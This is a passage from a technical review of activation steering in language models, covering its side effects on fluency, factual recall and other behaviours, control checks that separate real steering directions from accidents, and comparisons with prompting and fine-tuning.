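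With layer normalisation, the difference between coefficients of 100 and 2,000 matters less than their sizes suggest, because both remove practically all of the prompt's content at the steered position. If the vector and the original activation have about the same norm, the prompt contributes about 1 per cent of the next layer's input there at a coefficient of 100, and about 0.05 per cent at 2,000.

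The number of affected positions may matter more. "Anger" minus "Calm" changes two positions in a prompt of about 18 tokens, so most of the prompt is left intact. The wedding pair changes at least six positions in a prompt of only eight or nine. With a coefficient of 4, the wedding pair gave coherent text on the same prompt. This fits the explanation, since roughly a fifth of the original content would remain at each changed position. Adding the wedding pair to a much longer prompt would be an easy test of this. Chance may also have played a part, since the comparison rests on one printed completion for each pair.

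### The "worst" vector

Steering can also change predictions of unrelated text without making them worse. The team used a vector for "worst" to make GPT-2-XL expect negative reviews, then compared perplexity sentence by sentence on a sample of 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant.

At nearly every layer, the vector helped most with negative reviews and least with positive ones, as intended. But with a coefficient of 1, it lowered perplexity on all three groups from about layer 5 onwards. For negative reviews, the largest reduction was only about 4 per cent. The team considers this vector more disruptive than the wedding vector because it had a larger effect on text it was not aimed at.

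One possible explanation is that "worst" minus a blank contains both negativity and something common to reviews in general, such as strong opinions or superlatives. Using a word like "best" instead of the blank might have cancelled that common part. Whatever the cause, lower perplexity on unrelated text does not show that the vector changed only what was intended.

### Factual recall, reasoning and long conversations

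Turner and colleagues tested knowledge more directly with 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. GPT-2-XL predicted the missing word in each sentence, with and without the wedding vector. Steering made a negligible difference to how often the right word was the model's top prediction, or to how often it appeared in a longer list of the most probable predictions.

With so many sentences, chance should move such a score by less than half a percentage point, so the test would probably have detected even a small loss of factual recall. The result is good evidence about that vector and that kind of question, but little evidence about other pairs, especially those that need larger coefficients.

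The ConceptNet result is also weak evidence about reasoning, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine. Each ConceptNet item needs only one word, whereas a chain of reasoning fails if any necessary step fails. If steering raised the chance of an error from 1 to 2 per cent per step, accuracy would fall from 99 to 98 per cent on a one-step question, but from about 61 to 36 per cent on a problem with 50 independent steps. Testing GPT-2-XL on reasoning would not have revealed much, because the model was too weak at it.

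A related limitation of perplexity tests is that they use text someone else wrote, so the model makes each prediction from a correct beginning, however bad its previous prediction was. In a conversation, the model's own words become part of its input. A slight tendency to mention weddings in the first answer makes the model more likely to mention them again in the second, and a garbled sentence can degrade everything after it. Tests on separate sentences can't detect these effects.

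Methods that add a vector at every generated token may be more likely to cause damage in long texts. Braun cites a study in which applying vectors derived from worked examples over several generation steps made text less fluent. He also notes that the mean-difference vectors for Llama 2 lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of 1 and −1. But MMLU, too, tests single answers, and these vectors were averaged over many pairs.

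### Broader tests on newer models

Yang and colleagues tested side effects much more broadly in their comparison of 23 methods. They used eleven measures, including fluency, relevance to the user's request, exam knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. They expressed each change as a share of the measure's full range and averaged the eleven, so a loss of 0.10 means an average of ten percentage points per measure. They derived the vectors for each concept from 72 pairs of responses.

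Methods that steered more strongly generally caused more damage. On both Gemma 2 models, no method that changes activations got more of the concept into the answers than prompting without also causing more damage on average. One of the strongest methods adds learned vectors at every layer and varies their strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and by 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

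An average of eleven measures depends on how each is weighted, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8 per cent of them on both models. When a few measures dominated the random weightings, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore have reason to prefer a steering method.

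Some results for English requests show how much the methods differ. All scores run from 0 to 2, and Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave each method its best overall result:

| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, mean-difference vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| 2 billion, vector fitted to the training responses | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
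| 2 billion, vector fitted to prefer one response over another | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| 2 billion, prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| 9 billion, mean-difference vector | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |
| 9 billion, vector fitted to the training responses | 0.193 | 0.698 | 0.255 |
| 9 billion, vector fitted to prefer one response over another | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
| 9 billion, prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

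On the smaller model, the mean-difference vector reduces fluency almost as much as it strengthens the concept. Vectors fitted to make the model prefer one response over another lose less fluency for each point gained in the concept, and Yang and colleagues find that learned methods generally have the better trade-off. But on the larger model, the damage from the vector fitted simply to the training responses outweighs the gain in the concept.

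The damage also grew when requests were not in English. For the mean-difference vector on the smaller model, the concept gain was almost the same in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but fluency loss rose from 0.260 to 0.578 and relevance loss from 0.265 to 0.606.

On the smaller model, weak steering with some vectors slightly raised accuracy on the exam questions. The improvement disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed vector should have helped too, so the effect probably comes from a link between the concept and the task.

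These tests cover some of what the GPT-2-XL experiments left out, since the model had to work through mathematics problems in answers of up to 1,024 tokens. But the problems were from the easiest level of their collection, the answers scored for fluency had at most 128 tokens, and long conversations remain untested.

### Side effects in text that reads well

Steering can change a model's behaviour considerably while its text stays fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged about 50 prompt pairs for each vector and kept only steering strengths at which no sampled answer became very repetitive or rose in perplexity by more than 20 per cent. Another language model then scored each steered answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

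Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested. These effects were typically modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points. On the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second model largely agreed with the judge, but a human rater met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

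About 64 per cent of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. For instance, steering towards initiative also produced more examples and fewer short answers. Answer length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, so the vectors seem to change what the model includes as well as how much it writes.

Cosine similarity between two vectors was a poor predictor of how steering with one would affect the other's behaviour. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 per cent. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among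 combinations with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Low similarity to a refusal vector also did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues instead estimate what a vector will look like a few layers after it enters the model. From ordinary, unsteered text they learn a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a linear probe rⱼ that recognises behaviour j in the later activations. The forecast for adding vector vᵢ is

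predicted effect on behaviour j = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

A positive result predicts more of the behaviour and a negative one predicts less. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was correct 66 to 75 per cent of the time on its own selection of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant on any model. The new method was better at ranking the side effects of a given vector, and also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depends mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes.

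### Attempts to limit the damage

One way to limit the damage is to steer fewer positions. Bao and colleagues add their vectors only at a few prompt tokens rather than at every generated token. With 72 training examples per concept, they report a better balance between preserving the model's general abilities and resisting users who try to suppress the steered concept. The vector also still had an effect in contexts of about 1,000 tokens in a 32-billion-parameter model. Activation addition likewise changes only prompt positions, which may make it less damaging than steering at every token, but its vectors aren't trained to keep the text fluent.

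Another approach is to set a limit on lost capability and choose the steering settings within it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this for mean-difference vectors, then confirms the choice on separate data. These vectors are averages over contrast pairs, so the results don't directly apply to a vector from a single pair.

Combining several vectors adds to the risk. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and combined up to four at once. Text became less coherent as the number grew, and none of the ways of combining them avoided this. The study describes such vectors as effective with "just hundreds" of generated examples, which is still many more than one. The original activation addition team had some success combining a love vector and a wedding vector, each from one pair, but checked only a few completions.

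### Whether one example does more harm than many

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether vectors from one pair damage fluency or unrelated abilities more than vectors from many pairs. The small-sample test by Yang and colleagues stopped at six responses per concept and did not measure the full set of side effects. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) tested ten vectors, each derived from one pair, on three newer models. It found higher perplexity on general text with plain activation addition than with its own method, but this compares ways of applying a vector rather than numbers of pairs.

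In theory, a single pair should do more harm. The part of its vector specific to that pair displaces some of the prompt's content, as the noise model implied, and the forecasting formula suggests a further cost. With m for the shared direction and e for the pair's own deviation, as before, the predicted effect on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (W m) + rⱼ · (W e)

Averaging over many prompt pairs shrinks only the part of the vector that is specific to each pair. An averaged vector therefore still has the side effects of the shared direction, and a vector from a single pair has those as well as side effects specific to that pair.

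The amount of added damage depends on what e contains. In a small control test, Ong and colleagues found that a random direction changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. If e resembled random noise, it would change behaviour little. But the prompts in a pair differ in wording, length and format, which the model represents. A pair in which one prompt is much longer than the other could easily push the model towards longer or shorter answers, the most common side effect in that study.

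The vegan persona experiment suggests the same, but differences in vector length may explain its result. With equal coefficients, a vector could appear harmless simply because it hardly steers the model. A fair test would scale each vector to have the same effect on the target behaviour, then compare the damage.

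## Checks that separate a usable direction from an accident

One striking completion is weak evidence that a steering vector works. The model might have written something similar without steering, or the vector might work only on the prompt the experimenter used to tune it. A few extra runs can rule out many such accidents, and the simplest checks need no labelled data.

The check that needs the least compute is a run with the coefficient set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) always picks the most probable token, so any difference between two outputs must come from the coefficient. The zero run also shows whether the study's copy of the model still gives the original answers. With random sampling, two unsteered completions differ, so a fair comparison needs several steered and several unsteered completions.

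Comparing next-token probabilities with and without the vector gives more information than reading a completion, and it takes only one run for each condition. Turner and colleagues added the vector for " weddings" minus a blank at layer 16, with a coefficient of 1, to the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a". The token " wedding" became the most probable continuation, "br" (the start of "bridal") became more than ten times as probable, and words such as "game" and "conference" became less probable. They also calculated how much each token contributed to the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The token " wedding" contributed 0.781, and the runner-up, "br", only 0.024. A long list of unrelated words among the top contributors would be a warning sign. The prompt was an easy test, though, because " wedding" was already a likely continuation.

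### A random vector of the same length

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Turner and colleagues scaled random numbers to match the length of "Anger" minus "Calm" at each position. With a coefficient of 1, the completions looked much like unsteered ones. With a coefficient of 10, the text changed noticeably (the model began to call Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent as before. The comparison at 10 matters more because the real vector makes the model abusive at that strength.

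The team also measured how much each vector changed the next-token probabilities on dozens of prompts. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector did, so the anger vector doesn't work simply by disturbing the model more. A comparison with a random vector therefore has to measure the target behaviour, because total change alone would have ranked the random vector higher.

Random vectors are a weak control. In GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.025 with any given direction, so it has only a small component along any direction the model uses. Vectors from real text can have strong effects even when the text is meaningless. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for spaces from those for "fdsajl; fs" and scaled the result to the length of their anger vector. The completions became strange, and with a coefficient of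 1,000 the model produced keyboard-mashing. A stricter control for a single pair would therefore be the difference between two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length as the pair's vector.

One random vector is also too few. If a useless vector is as likely as each of k random vectors to have the largest effect, it beats them all with probability 1/(k + 1). This probability is 1 in 2 for one random vector, 1 in 6 for five (the number in the main comparisons of *What Does Activation Steering Control?*), and 1 in 20 for nineteen.

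Vu and Nguyen ran a version of this check on newer models. Their method rotates activations within a plane, so they replaced one or both of the directions that define the plane with random ones. With one random direction and the real refusal direction, steering worked noticeably worse on most models, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control. With two random directions, Qwen2.5-3B still responded, but its behaviour changed erratically with the angle. Testing several strengths is therefore useful, since an effect that appears and disappears unpredictably between neighbouring settings is probably an accident.

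### Does the vector only insert its words?

Adding only the word embeddings of "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 produced little or no extra anger, so the steering vector for that pair does more than insert two words into the prompt. The wedding vector is another clue, because it came from the plural " weddings" but mainly raised the probability of the singular.

The embedding check can't show that the extra content is the intended concept. A vector that fails it may still be useful for introducing a topic, because inserting a word is close to what the experimenter wants. The check does not apply to a one-shot optimised vector, which has no source words.

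### Comparing with a good prompt

A steering vector should also be tested against a prompt that simply asks for the behavior. The earlier comparison, which put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, did not test this. Turner and colleagues only wanted to know whether the vector and the extra word have different effects, and they noted that a sensible prompt would ask the model to talk about weddings a lot.

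Newer comparisons use proper instructions. Bao and colleagues include a prompt of this kind as a baseline in all their comparisons. In their example, the model is told to mention programming constructs even when they are irrelevant to the question, and is then asked about making a cake.

A direction that classifies examples correctly can be nearly useless for steering, so high classification accuracy doesn't replace a steering test. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks. Mean-difference directions, computed from 144 examples per concept, were among the best at detecting whether a text contained the concept. But their steering score, averaged across two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, was only 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse, at 0.098. Three kinds of fine-tuning averaged 0.615 to 0.741,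 and prompting with an instruction that a language model wrote for each concept averaged 0.894.

Text quality can distort comparisons with prompts, because a large enough coefficient can usually strengthen a trait at the cost of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, deal with this by searching for the coefficient at which steered text is as coherent as prompted text, and only then comparing how strongly the trait appears. Their results for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) were:

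| Model | Mean-difference vector | Trained steering at all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The trained method learns a separate strength for each token and imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering rule adds the same vector at every token. The trained method's success shows that steering can match a good prompt, but the method learned from up to 1,000 responses per trait, so we can infer little from it about vectors derived from one pair.

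Steering and prompting can also work together. With prompts alone, four models followed instructions about answer format 61.8 to 85.7 per cent of the time. Adding a trained vector with learned strengths at one layer raised this to between 83.2 and 93.1 per cent, though coherence fell by up to six points.

Steering can still outperform prompting on some measures. In the sentiment test described earlier, "Love" minus "Hate" reversed the sentiment of film reviews more often than prompting did, although the steered text was much less fluent. But a prompt takes a minute to write, so there is little reason to omit the comparison.

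### Prompts that played no part in the tuning

A vector from one pair uses almost no training data, but the experimenter may have tried hundreds of combinations of layer and coefficient. Suppose that 10 per cent of unsteered completions show the target behaviour and that a useless vector leaves this rate unchanged. The chance that at least four of ten completions show the behaviour is 1.3 per cent. But if someone tries all 342 combinations in the range that Turner and colleagues searched, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one combination reaches four out of ten is almost 99 per cent. If the experimenter then tests the winning combination on new prompts, a useless vector has only a 1.3 per cent chance of reaching at least four out of ten again.

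For every concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues try 14 strengths on ten instructions, choose the best strength using half of the instructions and report its score on the other half. *From Behavior to Mechanism* builds its vector from half of its 100 items and tests it on the rest. Braun keeps the questions used to build each vector separate from the 500 test questions. These splits don't protect against a fault that both sets share, such as the format of the questions.

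### Reversing the sign

Steering with −c instead of c separates the effect of the direction from that of the disturbance. If E(c) is the change in behaviour at coefficient c, the two parts are

directional part = [E(c) − E(−c)] / 2

common part = [E(c) + E(−c)] / 2

For example, if steering forwards raises a score by 0.6 and steering backwards raises it by 0.4, the directional part is only 0.1 and the common part is 0.5. Most of the apparent success then comes from disturbing the model in either direction.

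Braun applies the same idea with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. He fits a straight line to the average results and uses its slope as a score for how steerable the behaviour is. A change that is the same for positive and negative multipliers of equal size does not affect the slope.

Reversing the vector is a less informative test for topics, because if only 2 per cent of completions mention weddings without steering, the reversed vector has almost nothing to reduce. The test also can't show what a direction represents. A vector that promotes the answer letter B will promote A when reversed, and so pass.

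### Rebuilding the vector from different words

Rewording the pair tests whether the result depends on the wording. The new pair should keep the concept and change as much else as possible, including the answer letters if there are any. If the two pairs share a format, their vectors can have a high cosine similarity because of the format alone.

A low cosine between two vectors does not prove that either has failed. Braun and colleagues built vectors from different prompt formats, and these steered about equally well on average despite cosines as low as 0.07. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), the vector that most often moved answers to questions about short-sightedness in the right direction (75.6 per cent of the time) came from a different behaviour and had a cosine of −0.09 with the short-sightedness vector. For six of the study's seven sets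 of questions, the best vector came from another set.

Another useful control is to steer with a vector for an unrelated behaviour. If that vector works as well as the intended one, the effect is probably not specific to the concept.

The rebuilt vector should also be run through the same behavioural test, and the two vectors' results compared question by question. If they fail on different questions, the wording of the pairs probably caused the failures. If they fail on the same questions, the cause is more likely the behaviour or the questions themselves.

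### Counting the inputs on which steering backfires

An average can hide many failures. To find them, Braun and colleagues use questions with two possible answers and compare the logits of the two answer tokens. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ the one that does not, the logit difference for question x is

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

The odds of y⁺ against y⁻ are e to the power m(x), so a positive value means that the model prefers y⁺. The effect of steering is

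Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m(x)

and a question is anti-steerable if Δm(x) is below zero, which means that steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one.

Here is an invented example with six questions. The last column assumes that doubling the coefficient doubles every change:

| Question | Unsteered | Steered | Change | Steered, coefficient doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 | 5.0 |
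| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Average | −0.47 | 0.53 | +1.0 | 1.53 |

The average change is +1.0, but questions 5 and 6, a third of the total, move the wrong way. The number of wanted answers rises from three to four, because questions 1 and 2 switch to the wanted answer and question 5 switches away from it. Doubling the coefficient doubles the average change to +2.0 but brings the number of wanted answers back to three, because question 6 also switches away from the wanted answer.

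Across the seven prompt formats that Braun tested, 29 to 43 per cent of all answers moved the wrong way. A vector with no relevant content should move about half of them the wrong way, so a rate of 33 per cent is less impressive than it may sound. Small tests can't distinguish 33 per cent from 50 per cent. If 7 of 20 answers move the wrong way, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the range includes 50 per cent. With 100 questions, the margin shrinks to about 9 points.

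Increasing the steering strength does not reliably fix a weak effect. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful change in the logit difference at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted almost all of them, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic.

### Changing the answer format

The logit difference can be misleading if the vector encodes the answer letters rather than their meanings. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". It then reassigned the letters in the test questions but kept the same vectors. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

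Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly followed the original letters rather than the original meanings. Steering shifted the scores by 4.63 towards the target under the original assignment, but letter and meaning coincide there. Under the five other assignments, it shifted them by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter and by −0.97 to 2.18 towards the original meaning. In a related test, recording the activations before the answer options appeared removed 98.3 per cent of the letter effect. However, vectors for a different set of moral judgements followed the meaning more than the letters.

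These vectors were averages over many pairs, but the letters never changed places, so averaging couldn't remove their effect. Swapping the letters in the test questions is an easy way to detect the same fault in a vector from a single pair.

Results can differ again in free text. In two Llama 2 models, an established refusal vector clearly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in open answers. A sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score (−0.48) but made open answers more sycophantic (+1.11 according to the judges). Experimenters who want to steer conversations should therefore test the vector in conversations. They also need to test it on unrelated text, because a vector can pass every check on its target behaviour and still damage something else.

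### When to add pairs, write a prompt or fine-tune

If two differently worded pairs both steer in the right direction on average but move answers the wrong way on different questions, more pairs are likely to help, because averaging can cancel what is peculiar to each pair. A vector that follows an answer letter needs at least one more pair with the letters swapped. Averaging more pairs may not be enough if the pairs fail on the same questions, or if their directions agree little even after careful matching. For Braun's least steerable behaviours, about half the answers still moved the wrong way with 250 pairs.

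A prompt is the better choice if it produces the behaviour as strongly as the vector does and the text is at least as coherent. This is likely for personas and for concepts that are easy to describe. A vector can still be worth using alongside the prompt if the model follows the instruction only some of the time.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when even a good prompt doesn't produce the behaviour reliably, or when the behaviour depends on a condition, such as repeating a phrase only after a certain word. It needs more examples, but not necessarily thousands. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested a light form of fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations, using 72 positive responses per concept. It scored 0.701 and 0.722 at two layers of the smaller Gemma model, about the same as prompting (0.698 and 0.731), but fell well behind prompting on the larger one. A language model wrote the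 positive responses for less than 0.006 cents each, so a shortage of examples is seldom a good reason to rely on a single pair if someone can describe the behaviour in words.
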